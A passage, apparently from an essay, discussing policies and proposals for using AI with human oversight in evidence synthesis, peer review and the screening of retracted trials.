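The main organisations in evidence synthesis (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* in 2025. Under the statement, reviewers may use AI with human oversight if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their work. They remain responsible for the whole synthesis, including the decision to use AI, and should report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgments. The organisations also support RAISE, a set of recommendations for responsible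 AI use in evidence synthesis.

This is a reasonable policy, and it matches the principle of human oversight behind GRADErater. Disclosure would let readers see which ratings came from a machine. But reviewers will often struggle to show that a tool is good enough, because most published tests cover older models. Making reviewers responsible for AI ratings also doesn't ensure that they check them, and a reviewer who signs off 200 in an afternoon has probably checked very few.

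King and Worthington suggest that authors could submit an AI review, generated with the journal's official instructions, along with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. As Turner describes the proposal, the editor would also read a second AI review, generated with private instructions, and bring in human reviewers for hard cases. Turner would have an accountable person decide what a field should read.

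A similar procedure could work for complaints about published papers. A critic would submit the AI report and say which objections they had confirmed, and the authors would answer only those. Some rules that restrict AI in peer review would matter less here. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* links medical journals' stricter policies to concerns about confidentiality, and a published paper is no longer confidential, though the authors' raw data may be.

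Human decisions are least needed where a fault is easy to define and a mistake is easy to reverse. For example, a search service could let software exclude retracted trials without an editor's approval (Role 4 on the earlier scale of delegation), as long as it displays the reason and restores a trial when someone reports a mismatch. Requiring approval would add delay, and the editor might approve the matches without looking. The editor's time would be better spent on the disputed rejections, where the surgeon in the example was right four times out of five.
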